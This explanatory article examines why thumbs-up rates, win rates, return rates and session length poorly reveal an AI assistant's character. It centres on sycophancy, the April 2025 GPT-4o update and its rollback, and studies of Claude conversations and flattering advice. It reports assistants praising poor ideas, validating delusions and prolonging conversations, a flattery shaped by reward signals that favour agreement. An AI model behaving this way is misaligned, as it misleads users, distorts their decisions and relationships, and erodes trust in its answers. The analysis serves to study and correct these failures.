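# Engagement and satisfaction metrics as evidence of an AI assistant's character

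## What the usage metrics record and what an assistant's character is

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. Its developer may change the model several times a year while keeping the same product name, and a change can alter the assistant's manner as well as its knowledge. Before releasing a new version to everyone, the developer often gives it to a small share of users and records how often they press the thumbs-up button, which of two answers they pick, whether they come back and how long they stay. The developer then decides whether to launch the version based partly on those measurements.

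People who read usage counts usually also want to know what sort of assistant they are about to release, such as whether it will point out a serious flaw in a user's business plan or praise the plan without mentioning the flaw.

### The checks before a launch

A limited rollout is a release to only part of the user base. To compare two models, a company runs the rollout as an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to two groups, serves one the current model and the other the candidate over the same days, and compares the groups' averages. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute any gap too large for chance to the model. This is strong evidence that the model caused the gap, but it doesn't show which feature of the model was responsible.

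*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several checks that OpenAI then ran on ChatGPT models before the A/B test. Offline evaluations scored the candidate model on prepared datasets, without live users, for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treated these scores as a proxy for usefulness, meaning a quantity measured in place of the thing one cares about, usually because that thing is slow or expensive to observe.

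Internal experts also spend long sessions with each candidate, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". These testers know the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, but they also rely on taste. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and with answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a release. The most capable models were also tested for severe risks such as cyberattacks and red-teamed, meaning that testers deliberately tried to make them misbehave. OpenAI tried a candidate on a small number of users only after it had passed the safety checks and looked like an improvement. It then examined thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns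 in aggregate.

Each check misses something different. An offline evaluation covers only the situations its writers thought to include. Expert testers see fewer conversations, but they can notice qualities that no test measures yet. An A/B test reaches many more people but records little about each one. The checks can therefore give conflicting results, as they did for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched and withdrew within days.

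### Four metrics

The **thumbs-up rate** comes from users who choose to press a button beside a reply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, calculates it as the percentage of rated interactions that received a thumbs-up rather than a thumbs-down. Most replies get no rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Ratings were more common for a chatbot that Meta ran in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of its users gave at least one rating, but only 2.6% of the chatbot's messages received a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate is therefore 54% of rated messages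 or 2.6% of all messages, and a dashboard may show either figure under the same label.

Users can press the button as soon as they have read a reply, before they have acted on any advice in it, so the rate does not capture later changes of mind. It also leaves out most replies, and the people who rate are not a fair sample of the rest. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations differ in make-up from Claude's general traffic and may over-represent problematic ones. In their data, a rating covers the whole conversation, so an analyst cannot tell which reply prompted it.

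*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines the **win rate** as the probability that users prefer a model's response to its opponent's. Users supply the data by choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Some products ask for these choices during ordinary use. For example, Google tells users of AI Studio, its tool for developers, that they may occasionally see two responses and be asked to pick one. Public "arenas" collect the same kind of vote on a larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad".

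A win rate is relative, so a model can win most of its comparisons even when many users find neither answer acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. On average, 17.1% of the votes were for "both are bad", and a win rate calculated from decisive votes alone leaves these out.

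Analysts discard other votes too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, kept 137,293 decisive French-language votes from compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and dropped ties and turns without a vote. About 89% of the votes they kept followed a single exchange, so the win rate reflects first answers far more than later replies. They also note that these votes measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy. The voters are volunteers, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes them as leaning toward people already interested in AI, who may write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing real tasks. Comparisons inside a product reach a broader public, but some users decline to take part. One ChatGPT user, in a forum post titled *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, reports deleting the chat whenever it asks for a choice between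 responses.

The **return rate** is the percentage of people who come back over a chosen period, which is how Google Cloud explains "retention" in its account of HEART, a framework that Google's design teams developed for measuring products. The company calculates it from server logs, so users don't have to fill in a form. Nam and colleagues looked at developers who used the assistant during four weeks of spring 2025 and counted them as returning if they made at least one request in the next four weeks. A company running a two-week test could not have computed that figure before the test ended. Their sample also included only people who had made more than ten requests, so it excluded anyone who tried the assistant twice and gave up. They call retention a lagging signal that gives no detail about why a user was dissatisfied. The return rate also counts a person who solved the problem and needed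 no more help the same way as a person who left in disgust.

**Session length** is the number of minutes or messages in one sitting. Logs record it as the conversation happens, and the company must decide how long a silence ends a session. In HEART it would fall under engagement, meaning how often, how intensely or how deeply people use a product in a given period. It includes every active user, so it avoids the thumbs-up rate's problem of most users not responding. But it leaves out people who didn't use the assistant, a few very long sessions can pull up the average, and minutes alone don't show whether the user was absorbed, stuck or absent. Among the Google developers, conversations in which the user's messages showed annoyance lasted about ten turns, compared with six when the messages were positive and four when they were neutral.

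### Character and sycophancy

An assistant's character is the set of dispositions it shows consistently across users and situations, including how readily it disagrees, how it handles its own uncertainty, how it responds when a user is upset or mistaken, and whether it lets a conversation end. Describing this character need not imply feelings or motives, but it does imply something about how the assistant would behave in cases nobody has observed. For example, if an assistant agrees with a user about a tax rule, we learn little about its character unless we know how it would have replied to a user who held the opposite view.

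Sycophancy is the character flaw most relevant to user metrics. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe insincere praise of powerful people, usually for the flatterer's own gain. That motive doesn't fit an AI assistant, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) traces assistants' sycophantic replies to design and to training objectives that favor agreement and validation. Researchers therefore define sycophancy in assistants by behavior. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as unjustified agreement or endorsement, such as affirming the user's framing when the evidence is weak or the proposed action could do harm.

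*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a narrower test, which counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model answers correctly when the question is phrased neutrally. For example, a model is sycophantic if it answers "Canberra" when asked plainly for the capital of Australia but "Sydney" when a user insists that it's Sydney. If the model also gets the plain question wrong, its error doesn't count as sycophancy. The test is clear, but it needs a known correct answer, and a question about whether to leave a marriage has none. Only the broader definition is usable for personal advice, though it leaves more room for argument over what counts as unjustified.

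Three kinds of behavior tend to run together under the one word, and a reader of metrics does better to keep them apart.

- **Flattery** is excessive praise of the user or the user's work. It does not require agreement. As *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) observes, a model can praise without agreeing and agree without praising, so a test for agreement alone can miss it.

- **Validation** affirms what the user feels or believes, often without a word of praise. Validating a feeling and validating a belief are very different acts. A reply can acknowledge that someone is frightened of a colleague without confirming that the colleague is plotting against them. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude did confirm elaborate stories of persecution, with emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED".

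- **Behavior that prolongs contact** includes ending each reply with a fresh question or offer, or pressing on with a conversation when the user needs to stop. An assistant can do this while contradicting the user at every turn. One would expect it to show up in session length first, whereas flattery fits into a single short reply and may leave session length untouched.

Warmth does not belong on any of these lists. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) places the fault at the point where fitting in with the user socially starts to compromise the reply's "epistemic integrity", roughly its faithfulness to what is true and known. Whether a reply is at fault therefore depends on whether it keeps the facts straight or endorses a mistake, not on how kind it is. Training out friendliness may make an assistant less pleasant without making it more honest.

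Different dispositions can also produce the same agreeable reply. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes several modes of sycophancy, each a combination of traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality. In one mode, the agreement comes from gentleness, dependence and low prudence, and in another from liveliness, flexibility and low sincerity. The paper offers these as hypotheses to test. If they are correct, two assistants could be equally agreeable on average and still need different corrections.

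### From a number to a character

An assistant gets much of its character from training, particularly from reward signals, which are scores that the training process attaches to replies. As OpenAI describes it, developers take a model trained on a large body of text, train it further on examples of ideal responses, and then begin reinforcement learning. In that stage, the training process scores the model's responses to a prompt and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals may cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights shape the resulting behavior. If flattering replies score slightly better on a signal with enough weight, many small adjustments will make them more common, even if no developer asks for flattery. Some developers include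 users' ratings among the signals, in which case a metric that the launch team later uses to judge the assistant's character has also helped to form it.

A metric records how users responded to an assistant. Anyone who wants to know about character has to reason backward from the response to whatever caused it, and the reasoning fails when two different characters would produce the same number. Probability theory makes the point exact. Suppose the choice lies between a candid assistant and a flattering one, and the test returns a thumbs-up rate of 80%. The strength of that evidence is the ratio

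P(80% | candid) / P(80% | flattering),

the probability of seeing such a rate if the assistant is candid, divided by the probability of seeing it if the assistant flatters. Multiplying the odds one gave to candor before the test by this ratio yields the odds one should give it afterward. If the ratio is close to one, the test has changed nothing. A larger test will not rescue it if both characters lead to the same underlying rate, because extra users only narrow the margin of error around a figure that fits both.

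In a hypothetical case, two assistants each receive 1,000 ratings from people who asked for an opinion on a plan. For each assistant, 700 of the plans are sound and 300 have a serious flaw. The candid assistant gives specific comments and points out the flaws. It gets a thumbs-up from 95% of the people with sound plans, who find the comments useful, and from 45% of the people with flawed plans, for a total of 665 + 135 = 800. The flattering assistant praises every plan in general terms and gets a thumbs-up from 80% of each group, for a total of 560 + 240 = 800. Both score 80%. Sorting the ratings by plan quality would reveal the difference between the assistants, but the ratings do not record plan quality.

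Actual ratings are similarly ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to flag conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The flagged conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The rate was also above the baseline when the transcript contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below the baseline when there were signs that the user had acted or made value judgments against their own values, and those transcripts often included expressions of regret. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply, so the data cannot establish that users prefer to be misled. The pattern is consistent with users marking a conversation down only when they had noticed the harm.

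## How the April 2025 GPT-4o update passed its user tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The people who tried the new version before launch liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it praised users extravagantly and endorsed poor ideas.

OpenAI published its fullest account of the episode on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, added details and drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others on condition of anonymity. OpenAI's account is the better source for dates and procedures. Of the two, only the Times report identifies the winning version and the metrics on which it won, but much of this comes from unnamed sources.

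### How HH won

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that when OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, some colleagues asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the update, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping for gains in science, coding and less tangible traits such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave those to some of ChatGPT's users in A/B tests. Staff called the best performer HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI acknowledges that the A/B tests "seemed to indicate" that users liked the model, but the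 claim about daily return comes only from the four employees.

The order of these steps may have favored a flattering model. If the first screening round left only versions of similar ability, users' preferences would have depended more on manner. Choosing the top scorer from several candidates also selects for anything that raises the score, including traits nobody set out to add. Neither OpenAI nor the Times has said how close the finalists were, so this is only a suspicion.

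HH still had to go through the "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack channel was an informal discussion that never became part of the test results. OpenAI does say that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The difference affects how one judges the decision to launch, because ignoring a vague unease is easier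 to excuse than ignoring a warning that correctly named the flaw. The Times report does not make clear whether the people who approved the launch had read the channel.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good evaluation and A/B test results because of the testers' subjective impressions. It launched HH because users had responded well to it, and a week later it called that decision wrong.

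### The launch and the rollback

The rollout began on April 24 and finished on April 25. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved intelligence and personality. OpenAI expected users to find the change subtle and later admitted that its release notes had not explained enough. An April 26 article in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes changes to the model's memory and its science and mathematics skills, and reports that there was no official changelog.

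Complaints began almost immediately. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. People on X and Reddit began baiting the model to see how far it would go. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized.

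OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This can alter a model's manner within hours because it requires no retraining, but the model's underlying dispositions remain. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the company published its first explanation late on April 29.

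### What the checks covered

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. But none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring (copying a user's tone or views), but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

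A test for sycophancy was feasible at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and that OpenAI was already working on its own when it launched HH. The safety evaluations focused on malicious users, so they did not cover sycophancy, which can also harm users with no bad intent, such as someone who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan.

OpenAI concluded afterward that the A/B test's metrics lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The Model Behavior team had noticed over-the-top validation and an eagerness to prolong conversations. Either trait could plausibly bring people back, and the metrics could not distinguish these traits from better answers.

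Only the expert testers noticed a problem before launch. They could read whole replies and compare them with how they thought the assistant should behave. But their comments about tone and style were easy to treat as a matter of taste, especially for someone who read only a summary. A tester who objects to gushing language may be describing sycophancy without using the word. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns of this kind block a launch.

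### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On May 2 it explained that the update had combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable replies, and so probably amplified the shift.

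OpenAI calls this an "early assessment". It says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but each "may have played a part" once they were combined. It has also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that memory increases it broadly. The company has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, which would be needed to find out how much each contributed.

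Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose that training scores each reply by a weighted average of a primary signal and some newer signals that favor agreeable replies. A candid reply scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the newer ones, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. If one change shifts a quarter of the weight to the newer signals, the candid reply still wins, by 0.80 to 0.725. If a second change shifts another quarter, the flattering reply wins, by 0.75 to 0.70. Engineers who tested each change alone would have seen the candid reply win both times. OpenAI tested its adjustments separately and then evaluated the combined model, but without a test for sycophancy it had little chance of seeing this kind of reversal. Its actual weights are not public.

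The Times reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This explanation agrees with OpenAI's account about the role of user feedback but leaves out the other changes, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say which employees gave it. OpenAI's more tentative account is safer to rely on.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI relied on user preferences before April. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, OpenAI had trained it with data on which replies people chose in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Some of them warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on the signals in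 later updates because the model was so successful with users.

The same people said that early versions of GPT-4o with heavy training of this kind showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one of them anonymously in LM Arena, the public voting site also known as Chatbot Arena, it did far better than expected. Users' approval rose without much gain in measured ability, which suggests that flattery may have been responsible but doesn't prove it. A model can become better at drafting an email or explaining a form without improving at science problems, and voters would be right to prefer it.

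### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback restored a version from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. According to the Journal report that To Vima carried, the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

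If GG was already too agreeable, OpenAI's diagnosis is incomplete. The changes that distinguished HH from GG can explain why the problem got worse in April, but not how it began. Earlier training on users' choices is one possible cause, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of GG with earlier versions that would test this.

It also affects how to read the A/B test. HH was presumably tested against GG, the version in general use at the time, although neither OpenAI nor the Times confirms this. If so, both models were sycophantic, and even a good measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than GG. A candidate as sycophantic as GG would have shown no change. A team that wants to know whether its assistant flatters people therefore needs to measure it against a fixed standard as well as against the previous model.

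The harms that people have linked to GPT-4o should not all be attributed to HH. In March, before HH launched, Altman and other executives were receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. HH was the default for only about three days before the rollback began. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but it did not report which model version each case involved.

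### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI has not published figures showing how large HH's advantage was. Its two statements omit the win rate, the thumbs-up rate, the change in daily return rate, the number of participants and how long they took part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the testers were asked to overrule a very large lead or a tiny one.

Either would have been possible, because a very large test can detect differences that hardly matter. Suppose users cast a million independent votes between HH and its rival. The standard error of the win rate, which is the typical size of the variation due to chance, would be

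√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000) = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points. A win rate of 50.2% would then be four standard errors above an even split. The company could be confident that users preferred HH on average, even though HH would have lost 498 of every 1,000 comparisons.

The closest thing to a figure is a remark in the Journal report, which Low reproduces. One unnamed person who worked on the model said that training on user signals had produced not just a statistically significant bump in daily active users "but like a 'wow' bump". This recollection gives no number and concerns GPT-4o in general rather than HH.

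Legal actions have not yet made the test results public. In November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The announcement includes no results from the April tests. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) describes suits that eight US states filed in October 2026, which allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it. Courts have not established those claims, and the report contains no A/B figures. The most promising source may be a subpoena of June 12, 2026. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. Those records could include the test results,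 but the public may never see them.

Many of the people who objected after the launch were users, so it is also too simple to conclude that users were fooled and experts were right. Their complaints were user feedback too, and in them they explained what the model had done and why it was wrong, which they could not do with a thumbs-down. OpenAI says that it considered user feedback over the launch weekend, but it does not say whether the thumbs-up rate or the return rate fell. Those rates for HH might have fallen within two days, or they might have stayed high while the complaints piled up.

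Several explanations could reconcile the test users' approval with the public's anger. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if only 1% of them disliked HH, that would still be five million people, enough to fill social media with complaints while the average opinion stayed positive. Praise that seems pleasant in one reply may also become grating by the twentieth, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Some of the most widely shared replies were given to people who were deliberately provoking the model, so they may not resemble what ordinary users saw. The published evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

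Public reaction was an inconsistent guide to sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Scores of users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

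## Reading thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences

A thumbs-up and a side-by-side win both record what a user thought of a reply soon after reading it. That opinion is good evidence for many requests. For example, someone who asks for a shorter version of a paragraph can see whether the new one is shorter and still makes sense. Ratings are harder to interpret when users cannot see what makes an answer good, as often happens when they ask about their own plans, health or quarrels.

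### Why a flattering reply can get the better rating

Users usually rate a reply before they see its consequences. For example, a man who asks whether his angry email to his sister is fair will rate the reply before she has read the email. If the reply encourages him to send it and she stops speaking to him, he has little reason to go back and change his rating.

He also can't easily check the answer. He asked because he was unsure, and the assistant has heard only his side of the quarrel. If it tells him he is right, he can't see from the reply whether it considered his sister's view or just repeated his own.

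Agreement can look like quality even to someone who doesn't want praise. Suppose a tenant is 80% sure that her landlord is breaking the law. Before she weighs any arguments, she would give a reply that agrees with her an 80% chance of being right and one that disagrees a 20% chance. She will therefore favor the reply that agrees, even if she rates only for accuracy. The reply that disagrees may change her mind with good reasons, but the other can win her approval without giving any.

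*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), led by Mrinank Sharma, examined training data in which people chose between two replies. Whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which one people chose. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

An invented example shows how a few such cases can decide a launch. Two models answer the same mix of questions. In 90% of the rated replies, both earn 80% approval. In the other 10%, the user is wrong about something important. The honest model corrects these users and earns 50% approval, while the flattering model agrees with them and earns 80%. Their overall approval rates are

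honest: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

flattering: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 80% = 80%.

The worse model, which flatters users, has an approval rate three points higher. With 10,000 ratings for each model, the gap would be about five standard errors, so the company could be almost certain that users preferred the flattering model. To match that rate without flattering anyone, the honest model would need about 83% approval on the ordinary questions, which make up nine-tenths of its work. It could be slightly better on those questions and still have a lower approval rate overall.

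The gap equals the share of cases where the user is wrong multiplied by the approval the honest model loses in those cases. If users were wrong in only 1% of rated replies, the gap would shrink to 0.3 points, which many tests would miss. The flattering model would still mislead the same proportion of the users who needed correcting.

Self-selection can widen the gap in thumbs-up rates between an honest model and a flattering one. Suppose each model has 10,000 conversations, and the user is wrong in 1,000 of them. One user in 100 normally leaves a rating, but users who have just been corrected are annoyed enough to do so three times as often. The honest model gets 72 thumbs-up from 90 ordinary ratings and 15 from 30 corrected users, for a rate of 72.5%. The flattering model gets 80 out of 100. The gap is 7.5 points, up from the 3 points it would be if corrected users left ratings at the normal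 rate, even though users' opinions are the same in both cases.

Side-by-side choices can have the same problem. If users have no preference in 90% of comparisons and pick at random, but choose the flattering reply 70% of the time in the rest, the flattering reply wins 52% overall. However, some users may become suspicious of the praise when they can also see a reply that disagrees with it. Side-by-side tests might therefore favor flattery less than thumbs ratings do, but finding out would require running both methods on the same prompts.

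### Anthropic's study of rated conversations

In an Anthropic study of Claude presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sharma and colleagues looked for these effects in real ratings. They estimated how common certain patterns were using 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They studied approval using a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025.

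They were looking for "disempowerment potential", their term for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three types of distortion. For beliefs, a moderate grade meant that Claude validated a questionable belief or failed to challenge a misperception, and a severe grade meant that it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information.

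The grades for values and actions depend heavily on the user's behavior. Even without any flattery, a conversation can get a moderate grade for values if the user regularly asks Claude to settle questions of right and wrong, or for actions if the user keeps asking what to do about significant decisions. The grade for beliefs is closer to a measure of sycophancy, since Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright fabrication.

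The researchers found that more than 95% of the grades fell within one level of the human grade. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations that had any moderate or severe feature of interest.

Anthropic reported severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and actions in about 1 in 6,000. Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. An approval rate for the whole product therefore mostly reflects subjects where the problem seldom arises.

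Across all rated conversations, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations graded moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than this for all three kinds of distortion. Sharma and colleagues considered adjusting for subject but found the same pattern across subjects, so they reported only combined results.

The reversal came in conversations where users appeared to have acted or made a value judgment against their own values. Some had sent relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". According to Anthropic, users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably even when they appeared to have acted on those beliefs.

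The reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears for the idea that people rate a conversation lower once they notice the harm. The classifier often identified a regrettable action because the user expressed regret in the same conversation. A person who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is likely to press thumbs-down, so the low approval partly results from how the researchers identified these cases. People who took Claude's advice and were happy with the result would not be in the group, so the data do not show that acting on an assistant's advice generally lowers approval.

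Such cases were also very rare in the December sample. The researchers found signs of regrettable actions in 0.018% of conversations and no sign of value judgments that users had come to reject. They regard these rates as minimums because users may feel regret without returning to tell the assistant, or may never recognize the harm.

Timing could explain some of the higher approval for flagged conversations. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential also became more common, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings in general. If they were twice as common from June onward as before, timing alone would raise their approval about one percentage point above the overall baseline. A comparison within each month would remove this effect, but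 Sharma and colleagues describe only a comparison with the overall rate.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at whether a subject became more popular in months when it had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology, where 1 would be a perfect match, and −0.92 for software development. But these figures cover only about 14 months, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will correlate strongly. The researchers do not claim that disempowerment potential attracted the users.

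In their last test, the researchers examined preference models, which developers train on people's choices to predict which replies people would favor. Developers can then use the models' scores as a reward signal. The researchers generated 3,600 conversations in which a poor reply could undermine the user's judgment, and kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. They drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify each reply by whether it supported disempowerment.

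They then used best-of-N sampling, which selects the reply that the preference model scores highest out of N replies. The score has no influence when N = 1 and more influence as N grows. If the preference model rewarded disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies would rise with N. With a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, that share did not change substantially. Two artificial selectors, one that always chose disempowering replies and one that always avoided them, showed how far the share could have moved in either direction.

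The standard preference model thus neither shared nor corrected for the bias seen in the thumbs ratings. The examples also make the result hard to interpret. In one, a tired user who has a report due and has not eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". In the higher-scoring reply, the assistant tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. In the lower-scoring reply, it gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user and asks what sounds more doable. The classifier counted the first reply as disempowering, though many people would find it more helpful. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier was noisy and sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best".

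### Experiments on flattering advice

Experiments can randomly assign people to flattering or critical replies and compare their reactions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants.

They first measured how often 11 models available in 2025 endorsed what users had done. One dataset consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Another dataset consisted of statements describing harmful actions such as deception or forgery. Many replies to these did not clearly take a side, but 47% of those that did endorsed the action. Across the datasets, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often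 than people did.

Two of the experiments used four disputes from the Reddit forum. Participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. One, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the other, with 801 people, some participants were told that a human had written the reply. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

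The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one. Most scales ran from 1 to 7, but the trust scales ran from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
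| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A launch team would normally see something like the first two rows. In the live chat, the flattering version scored about 9% higher on quality and 13% higher on willingness to use it again, and either result would look like a reason to launch it. The team would not see that people who used this version were also more certain they were right and about 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

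Participants do not seem to have recognized the flattery. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), they often called the chatbot "objective" or "fair", and did so about as often when it was set to take their side as when it was set to oppose them. If people cannot tell a partisan adviser from an impartial one, their quality ratings will not show the difference.

The experiments are a limited guide to product launches. The flattering chatbot was fairly realistic, since it endorsed actions about as often as commercial models did. But according to the preprint, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few developers would release an assistant that condemns every user. A candid assistant would sometimes agree, sometimes disagree, and often say that both people had a point. People might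 rate it higher than the critical chatbot, in which case flattery would have less of an advantage than the table suggests.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison group. They found that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval, which made such a group hard to create. This also suggests that an assistant may encourage a user without praise if it helps with a bad plan and raises no objection.

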